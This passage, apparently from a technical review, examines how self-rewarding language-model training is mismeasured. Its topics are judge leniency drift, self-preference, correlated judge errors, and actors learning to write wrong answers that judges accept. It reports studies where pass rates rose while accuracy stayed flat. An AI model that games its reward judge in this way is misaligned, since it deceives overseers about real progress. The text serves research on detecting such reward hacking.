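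The ambiguity matters for the choice of anchors. If the old checkpoint's answers serve as anchors, their score rises from 0 to 0.8, so the measured gain in leniency is 0.8. But the old judge's score of 0 includes its self-preference, $s_1$. Without self-preference, the score would have been $-s_1$, so the true gain is $0.8 + s_1$ and the measured gain is too low by $s_1$.

The bias can hide the drift completely. If the first checkpoint favours its own answers by 0.4 logits and the second is 0.4 logits more lenient towards all answers, the anchors' scores don't change. This bias affects every comparison with the first checkpoint, but not a comparison between the second and third, provided that neither gives the first checkpoint's answers special treatment.

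Anchors written by the new checkpoint produce the opposite error. Their score rises from 0.5 to 1.7, and this gain of 1.2 overstates the increase in leniency by $s_2$. If neither self-preference is negative, the true increase is between 0.8 and 1.2.

Anchors by an unrelated author solve the problem, because neither judge grades its own answers. If the new judge scores these anchors 0.9 logits higher than the old one does, the gain in leniency is 0.9, $s_1$ is 0.1 and $s_2$ is 0.3. Using the first checkpoint's answers as anchors saves only a few grading calls, which doesn't justify a bias of unknown size.

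### Measuring favouritism without measuring quality

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that the obvious measure of self-preference, the difference between the grades a judge gives its own answers and the grades it gives other answers, can be badly wrong. In the study, four families of open-weight models made 9,312 judgments on pairs of answers from the same four families. No model judged its own answers, so the study measured judges' preference for their own model family.

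Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same family's answers and found that the judges in all four families favoured their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, and Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, so both families had an advantage of 7.6 points. By the more obvious measure, Qwen favoured its own family by 16 points and Yi didn't favour its own at all, but that measure mostly tracked which families wrote better answers (a correlation of 0.95).

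Comparing judges' numerical grades on the same answers is still not enough, because the judges may differ in severity. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then scored every question's eight answers from 0 to 5 and ranked them, without seeing which model wrote each one. The table gives three measures for five of the judges. The first two compare how a judge treated its own answers with how the other judges treated them.

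| Judge | Extra points | Places closer to first | Rivals ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.32 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −0.75 | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.02 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.64 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. A severe judge with a strong self-preference would produce this pattern, because the difference in points combines severity with self-preference. Ranks remove severity that applies equally to all answers. The last column combines self-preference with answer quality, which is why the weak Qwen models have modest values there.

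All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. However, ranks also have a ceiling. The other judges gave Opus's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so Opus could move them up by only about one place, and it moved them up by 0.97. Opus's figure is lower than Sol's partly because its answers were already near the top.

This study uses the judgments of seven other models as its standard because the doctors' review was unfinished. A judge that was right about its own answer when the other seven were wrong would therefore appear to favour itself.

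### Better answers and harder questions

Tasks with checkable answers avoid that difficulty. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had models choose between their own answer and another model's on mathematics, factual questions and code. On mathematics, in cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen and Llama models were right about 97% and 95% of the time when they chose their own, so most of their apparent self-preference was good judgment.

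In the rarer cases where its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own 86% of the time.

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one may be favouring itself, or it may be unable to recognise the correct answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to choose that one, the cause is poor judgment. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

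The rest is still large for some judges. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B was 20 percentage points more likely to choose its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. That figure comes from only 20 problems, but the gap was 19 points on 50 factual questions.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that mark each criterion as met or not met, as many self-rewarding systems do. They divided the rate at which each judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for unrelated models' failures. A judge that is equally lenient towards both has a ratio of 1. When the criteria were software tests, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, while ten of the other eleven judges had ratios between 0.8 and 2.2.

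A ratio of 20 is less surprising than it sounds, because GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct and its rate for other models' failures was probably tiny. A rise from 1% to 20% is a ratio of 20 and a rise from 40% to 60% is a ratio of 1.5, but in logits these rises are 3.2 and 0.8.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger when judges picked the better of two answers than when they graded answers separately. This is mildly reassuring for loops like Yuan and colleagues', which grade one answer at a time. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but didn't remove it.

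For open-ended tasks, human scores can stand in for an answer key. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and grade all the answers. Three trained people also scored each answer. The researchers used a regression to predict each model's grade from the human score, giving every judge its own intercept, which captures severity, and its own slope, which captures how closely its grades follow the human ones. The regression also included one term for the judge's own answers and another for answers by models from the same family.

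GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a positive bonus, while Llama 3 8B's bonus was negative. The positive bonuses were around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average grades mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.00, so even a bonus this small could change the order of two similar models. Awuni and colleagues ran a similar check with human labels. Adding the labels hardly changed the effect of belonging to the judge's family (0.37 logits without them and 0.38 with them).

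Not every study finds self-preference after such adjustments. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges appeared to favour their own work, but the effect vanished once the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges whose scores barely separated good work from bad. Overall, the evidence supports a real effect that differs greatly between models and is often much smaller than raw comparisons suggest. Expressed in logits, Awuni and colleagues' estimates are close to the 0.41 that Katoch and colleagues found for a GPT-4 judge's preference for its own family, although the 0.41 figure has no confidence interval. A bias of that size in the anchors would be comparable to the drift a researcher is trying to detect.

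### Favouring an author or favouring a style

Style may partly explain the disagreement about the direction of the effect. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between their own answer and another that two outside judges had scored about equally. They counted how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted a baseline from pairs in which both answers came from other models. The difference ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

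Yang and colleagues intended the baseline to remove general tastes, such as a liking for long answers. But their definition counts every pair of other models' answers both ways round, so the baseline equals half the rate at which the judge keeps its choice when the order changes, whatever the judge's taste. A model that writes ornate answers but prefers plain ones would therefore get a negative score even if it treated its own answers like any others.

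Several findings suggest that judges respond to the text rather than to knowing who wrote it. When Ansari and colleagues told the judges who wrote each answer, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). Tokens in answers from the judge's own model family were about twice as probable as those in other answers. Adding predictability to the analysis reduced the family effect from 0.30 logits to 0.12. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing.

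If a judge adds 0.4 logits to every answer its own checkpoint wrote, the bonus cancels when DPO compares two of those answers, just as uniform leniency does. But a preference for familiar text would still affect the comparison, because some of a model's answers are more typical of it than others, and training would favour the typical ones.

Even a bonus that a judge gives equally to all its own answers no longer cancels out when it compares them with another model's answers. The method in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* takes some rejected answers from the original model, so this bonus would give the current model's answers an unearned advantage when the current judge compares them.

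### What counts as "self" in a series of checkpoints

Each checkpoint is a slightly altered copy of the one before, so a judge may also favour its predecessors and successors. The nearest evidence comes from *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which studied judges that grade their own "students", meaning models trained on text that the judge or a related model wrote.

In the main experiments, two large models each trained a student, and then both judged the students against each other. The leakage score is how far a student's win rate under the related judge exceeds its average win rate under the two judges, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other judge, the average is 50% and the score is 20%. The table gives the average scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 under different relationships.

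| The judge's relationship to the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

Passing the text through an intermediate model barely weakened the effect, but students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none. The judges were poor at recognising their students' answers, so a judge can favour those answers without knowing where they came from. Rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits roughly halved the score in one comparison, from 17.5% to 9.0%.

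The score also depended on the type of training. It was only 5.2% when the students learned from the judges' preferences through DPO instead of copying their text. Self-rewarding training usually works through preferences, so a single round may add little favouritism of this kind. But successive checkpoints share nearly all of their weights from the start, so they are more closely related than any teacher and student in the study. Nobody appears to have measured how self-preference fades from one checkpoint to the next.

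This gap matters because a full grid can identify each judge's self-preference separately only if judges score outputs from neighbouring checkpoints as they would those from unrelated models. With three checkpoints, the grid has nine averages and eight unknowns: three qualities, three severities and three self-preferences, minus one to set the zero point. If the assumption holds, that is enough to identify all three self-preferences and leave one check.

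Suppose three checkpoints are equally good and equally severe, and each gives a bonus of 0.4 logits to its own answers and 0.2 to those of an adjacent checkpoint:

| | Answers 1 | Answers 2 | Answers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Judge 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A statistical model that includes a term for self-preference but none for preference for neighbours fits all nine numbers perfectly. In that fit, the middle judge is 0.2 logits more lenient than the others, its answers are 0.2 logits better, and it has no self-preference. All three conclusions are wrong, and the spare check doesn't detect the errors. Unrelated anchors would reveal them, because all three judges would give those anchors the same score.

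Anchors should come from an author unrelated to the judge. They shouldn't come from the judge's model family, from a model whose text helped to train the judge, or from a model that learned from the judge's text. Exam boards generally take a similar precaution by not letting examiners mark their own pupils' scripts. Developers often don't disclose their training data, so it is safer to use answers by two or three different authors, including people.

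A judge's bias for or against an anchor author cancels out of the drift calculation if it stays the same at every checkpoint. But training may change the bias, for example by moving the model's own style closer to the author's, and that would distort the drift estimate. Calculating drift separately for each author can reveal this. If the judge seems to have become 0.9 logits more lenient towards one author's anchors and only 0.5 towards another's, and the difference is too large to be chance, no single figure describes its drift.

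## Shared errors, and answers trained to please the judge

The many-facet Rasch model assumes that judges' errors are independent and that quality means the same thing throughout training. Using anchors by unrelated authors doesn't ensure that either assumption holds. If every judge overrates the same answers, or if the actor learns to write answers that judges overrate, the model counts the inflated ratings as higher quality.

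### Repeated calls to one judge

A judge that overrates an answer once will usually overrate it again. Averaging $K$ calls therefore reduces only the variance from repeated scoring, not the variance from the judge–essay combination. With Sunkavalli's figures for the two, the error variance of the average is

$$3471 + \frac{1877}{K}.$$

This falls from 5,348 with one call to 3,642 with 11, and no number of calls brings it below 3,471. An analyst who treats the 11 calls as 11 independent judges divides the whole 5,348 by 11 and reports 486. The standard error then looks like 22 points when it is really 60. A nominal 95% interval would extend 43 points either side of the average, and would contain the score that a very large panel of such judges would settle on only about 53% of the time. (These figures leave out the judge's severity, which is also the same in every call.)

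An analyst makes this mistake in a Rasch analysis by entering the calls as separate ratings. The analyst can avoid it by entering one grade per answer or by counting each of the 11 grades as one-eleventh of a rating.

Much of the variation between calls comes from random sampling, which the researcher can turn off. When Sunkavalli did so, between 38% and 100% of the variation disappeared, depending on the judge. A judge can therefore give an essay the same score on every call and still be just as wrong about it.

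Halo causes a similar problem when a judge grades several criteria in one call. After accounting for quality and severity, Sunkavalli found that the cheaper judges' remaining errors on different criteria had a median correlation of 0.31. Using a separate call for each criterion reduced it to 0.16.

### Hierarchical rater models

The many-facet model also becomes overconfident when several judges grade the same work. Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, point out that it treats each grade as independent evidence about the candidate. With enough judges, the margin of error on a candidate's estimated ability would shrink almost to zero after a single essay, even though the candidate might have done much better or worse on another topic.

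Their hierarchical rater model adds a step in between. A candidate's ability first determines, with some randomness, the score that a response deserves, which they call the ideal rating $\xi$. Rater $r$ then gives the response a score of $k$ with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(k - \xi - \varphi_r)^2}{2\psi_r^2}\right),$$

where $\varphi_r$ is the rater's leniency (negative for a severe rater) and $\psi_r$ is the rater's inconsistency. In data from a Florida mathematics test, Rater 16 had a leniency of −0.25 and an inconsistency of 0.72. On a 0–4 scale, this rater would give a response that deserves a 3 the right score about 52% of the time, a 2 about 32% of the time and a 4 about 12% of the time. Rater 13, with values of −0.07 and 0.43, would get it right 87% of the time.

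Patz and colleagues compared the many-facet and hierarchical models on simulated grades from three raters. For a candidate of middling ability, the 95% interval was 1.26 units wide under the many-facet model and 2.18 under the hierarchical one. For the weakest and strongest candidates, the many-facet model's intervals missed the true values. The comparison favored the hierarchical model because that model had generated the data. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) found that the hierarchical model performed consistently better than a model with no rater effects. But Linacre, in *The Hierarchical Rater Model from a Rasch Perspective*, described the research as at an early stage and called for a version built on Rasch principles.

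In a self-rewarding run, the actor is the candidate and each of its answers is one response. Adding judges can help establish what score an answer deserves, but measuring the actor's ability requires more answers.

The hierarchical model still assumes that raters err independently given an answer's ideal rating, so it would treat 11 calls to one judge as 11 independent ratings. The analyst has to combine the calls first or add a layer for the rating that judge tends to give each answer. A second limit is that the ideal rating is, as Patz and colleagues say, essentially a consensus of the raters. If five checkpoints all give a polished wrong answer a 5, the model will estimate its ideal rating as 5.

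### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps less when they tend to be wrong about the same answers. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of answers with known better and worse members. The table gives results for the same 400 pairs.

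| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Three Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| All six large models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The three most accurate judges came from different companies, yet their errors overlapped the most. Faulty labels may explain part of this overlap. If 3% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently misjudged 5% of the pairs, the judges' apparent errors would correlate at about 0.33. Random label errors barely changed the correlation for the ten weaker judges, but they matter more when judges are rarely wrong.

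Other studies have also found correlated errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the answer key. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Even when they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time, compared with over 99.9% if their errors had been independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as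 Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging system.

The closest evidence on successive checkpoints comes from two judges that Hossain and colleagues trained from the same starting model with different random seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. At a correlation of 0.38, five checkpoints would be equivalent to two independent judges. In a self-rewarding run, they are probably equivalent to fewer than two, since successive checkpoints are even more closely related than those two judges.

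Shared errors cancel out of a paired test for drift, but they harm estimates of quality and the significance tests based on them. Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges preferred one side. The result was significant in 79% of samples when they counted every vote separately, and in 52% when they counted each answer pair once.

### Higher pass rates without more correct answers

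Mistakes that judges share become more serious when training rewards the actor for producing them. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Each of the two iterations used four answers to each of 128 problems. Zhou compared the judge's verdicts on 1,319 other problems with a hidden answer key.

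Across three runs, this raised the average pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20. Correct answers had nearly always passed, so the increase came from wrong answers passing more often.

To find out whether the judge or the answers had changed, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 problems, the share it accepted rose from 0.65 to 0.89. With larger models, it rose from 0.44 to 0.93 (8 billion parameters) and from 0.60 to 0.89 (14 billion). The judge was the same, so the wrong answers must have become more convincing. Those it accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and they had a tidy structure but faulty arithmetic.

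In a control experiment, Zhou kept the training method and data but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's inflation did not grow, so the cause was the judge's reward and not DPO itself.

The low accuracy was deliberate. The actor had to return its answer in a fixed format with its reasoning turned off, although the same model solves about 93% of these problems when it can work through them. This matters because accuracy limits how far the pass rate can exceed it. If $a$ is the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers accepted and $m$ the share of correct answers rejected, then

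$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - a\,m \le 1 - a.$$

When the actor could reason and started with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.88, the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. On a test of factual questions, where accuracy was 0.89, the pass rate was slightly lower than the accuracy. But a poor judge can also produce a small gap when few answers are wrong. This happened in one of the runs with reasoning, where the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

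Judges that took no part in training also accepted more of the later wrong answers. The table shows one of the three runs. The last column converts each rise to logits.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Rise in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the actor's own model) | 65% | 91% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 1.2 |
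| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% | 0.5 |

Llama was much less affected than Gemma, so the protection from using another model family depends on which family it is. Requiring all three families to accept an answer helped only while the actor was training against its own judge. When Zhou used that unanimous verdict as the reward, the share of wrong answers passing all three rose from 41% to 73%.

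The effect does not always occur. With Gemma-3-12B as both actor and judge, pass rates rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models on visual mathematics problems with a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, and accuracy on one benchmark rose from 25.0% to 30.9%. Their main reward was how often the model's attempts agreed on an answer, and the judge could adjust it only within limits. They warn that using the judge's raw scores as the reward often makes training unstable, although it still raised accuracy to 27.3% in their test. The starting accuracy of 25% left plenty of room for the kind of inflation that Zhou found, so room alone doesn't predict how much a model will exploit its judge.

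The problem also occurs when the actor's reasoning is left on. Zhou had a small model reason normally and write 16 programs for each programming problem, then let the judge choose one. The judge's pass rate exceeded the share of programs that worked by 0.20 for a single program and by 0.59 for the judge's choice out of 16. The chosen programs worked 29% of the time, barely more than the 27% for a single program.

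### Judge drift and answer appeal

The Rasch model has no term for an answer that pleases the judge without being better. Suppose the judge's grades depend on

$$\theta_n + b_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k,$$

where $b_n$ is the answer's undeserved appeal. Quality and appeal both belong to the answer, so if all the judges respond to appeal in the same way, grades can reveal only the sum of the two. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar equation, in which a judge's score is true quality plus bias plus noise. It defines reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better) as training that increases the bias.

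In Zhou's experiment, the frozen judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose by 1.5 logits. Because the judge was frozen, anchors would have shown no drift, and a Rasch analysis would have attributed the whole rise to higher answer quality, even though all the answers were wrong.

The table shows how to tell the possible causes of a rising self-grade apart. It leaves out chance variation and self-preference.

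| What changed | Current judge on anchors | Frozen judge on new answers | Answer key on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge became more lenient | Higher | Same | Same |
| The answers became more appealing but no better | Same | Higher | Same |
| The answers became better | Same | Higher | Higher |

The last two rows differ only in the final column, which no judge can fill in. In the earlier two-checkpoint example, cross-grading estimated a gain of 0.8 logits in leniency and 0.5 in quality. That 0.5 could combine a 0.1 gain in actual quality with a 0.4 gain in appeal, or a 0.3 loss in actual quality with a 0.8 gain in appeal.

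Correcting the scores for severity, or going back to an earlier judge, deals with drift but doesn't stop the judge from favoring answers trained to please it. Freezing the judge may even make it easier for the actor to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, describes a comparison of two rewards based on a model's confidence in its own answers. The model had learned to exploit the frozen version by about step 100, while the version that changed with the model held up for 150 steps. However, rewards that changed with the model collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

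Comparing the training judge with a stronger one can reveal part of the problem. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a run in which rewards from a small judge rose quickly while those from a much larger judge rose only a little. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares its training judge with a stronger judge from another family every 20 steps. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge can't make the gap between them grow, because it shifts all of that judge's scores by the same amount.

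This argument holds for severity but not for a bias that depends on the answer, as in Zhou's experiment. A growing gap is still a useful warning, though if the training judge is the current checkpoint, its drift could be the cause. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence, because both judges may have overrated the same answers.

### Checking the current answers

The most direct remedy is to have people, or a program that can verify correctness, check some of the newest answers at every checkpoint. Detecting a large failure takes relatively few checks. If the judge wrongly passes 15% of answers and wrongly fails 5%, its pass rate is 10 points too high, and by the earlier sample-size formula, about 150 checked answers give an 80% chance of detecting the excess. Confirming a small improvement takes many more. For example, showing that accuracy rose from 20% to 25% takes about 1,090 checked answers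 from each checkpoint.

Combining a few human checks with many grades from the judge reduces human labeling only to a limited extent. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. This limit applies to self-rewarding training, where the judge and the actor are the same model.

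The checks have to continue throughout training. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every combination of judge and graded model on answers of known quality, and each iteration of self-rewarding produces a new combination. Once people have scored some of the new answers, the analyst can use those as a second set of anchors and estimate the judge's severity on them separately. Zhou's frozen judge would then look unchanged on the original anchors but about 1.5 logits more lenient on the new wrong answers.

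Known answers can also go into the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a self-evaluating model whose accuracy eventually collapsed while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for only 1% of the prompts prevented this. The choice of prompts may matter, since *Checking the Checkers* reports a study in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose at random.

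Once a check is part of the reward, it is no longer an independent test, so the developer also needs checks that the model never trains on. *S³Gym* (2026) has a suitable design for tasks that a program can score. A model plays text-based games and estimates the reward for each of its moves, while the benchmark records the true reward and hides it from the model.

Human checkers need enough time and information to find mistakes. Zhou cites work by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. People who rate answers quickly might therefore reward the same polish that fools the judge.

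### Having the judge answer first

Zhou's remedy is to have the judge solve the problem and write down its answer before comparing it with the actor's. When the prompt only told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to state its own answer first, with the actor's answer still visible, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that was not shown the actor's answer did equally well, and accepted 97% of correct answers.

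This also worked as a training reward. Over two iterations, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed flat.

The order of the steps may not explain the whole improvement. The judge's committed answers were right 97% of the time, an accuracy this model can't reach without working through the problems. In the standard set-up, Zhou limited the judge's output to 256 tokens. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems first had 2,048 tokens and could reason, while the ordinary judge again had 256. A fairer test would give both judges the same number of tokens for reasoning.

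Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same benefit but also a limit. On a programming task about merging intervals, an ordinary judge accepted 90 of 96 flawed programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another. Having the judge answer the task itself first reduced both counts to zero. The method failed on a task where the judge's own answer was wrong, and in one run the candidate solutions converged on exactly that wrong answer.

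Zhou's programming results also depended on the judge's ability. When the judge answered first, the gap between pass rate and true success fell from 0.38 to 0.23 with an 8-billion-parameter judge, but rose from 0.59 to 0.64 with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

A judge that relies on a wrong answer can also reject correct ones. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested five models with a false reference solution. In the worst cases, all five gave zero to a fully correct response that differed from the reference. A judge that relies on its own wrong answer in the same way would train the actor to repeat the mistake.

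This risk is greater in ordinary self-rewarding training than in Zhou's experiment, where the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the actor, with its reasoning turned off, only about 20%. If both roles can reason equally well, the judge will struggle with the same questions as the actor. Suppose the judge can solve only 20% of the questions that the actor got wrong, and its wrong answers match the actor's 60% of the time, as in Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice data. It would then accept 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the actor's wrong answers.

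When the judge and the model are equally able, having the judge answer first amounts to rewarding the model for agreeing with itself. This can work for a while, because wrong answers often differ from one another. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study that used the model's most common answer as the answer key. At the start, only 37% of these keys were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct, since most wrong answers didn't match a wrong key. Training then makes the model's answers more alike. In another study in the same review, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept rising. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports the same pattern, with accuracy collapsing just as self-agreement jumped.

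### Tasks with no answer to check

Self-rewarding is most attractive for tasks such as advice, essays and design, where the judge has no single right answer to commit to. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but leaves this to future work. A rubric written before the judge sees the answer would stop the judge from adapting its standards to that answer, but the actor could still learn what the judge tends to count as meeting the rubric.

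Another approach is to count faults. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to show people wearing different clothes. Many pictures can be equally good, but a wrong sleeve length or a changed face is a definite fault. GPT-5-mini looked for faults and supplied the reward, and the larger GPT-5 evaluated the results. Training on fault-based scores gave a lower weighted fault count (5.31) than training on a rubric (5.60). However, both judges came from OpenAI, so they may miss the same faults. The human study covered only 25 samples and tested whether people preferred the pictures with lower fault counts, not whether they preferred the trained model's pictures.

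The developer can still check some parts of an open-ended answer, such as quotations, calculations and factual claims. If the judge's grades rise while the error rate in these parts stays the same or grows, the rise is suspect. But the actor might improve the checkable parts and get worse at the rest, so the developer also needs people to compare whole answers.

Blind comparisons by people work well for checking whether higher grades from the judge reflect better answers. Each rater sees an old and a new answer to the same prompt in random order, so the rater's severity affects both equally. If people prefer the new answer 60% of the time, about 200 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If the judge's grades have risen by a logit but people show no preference after several hundred comparisons, the developer should attribute the rise to the judge's leniency or the answers'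 appeal to the judge until there is evidence that the answers have improved.
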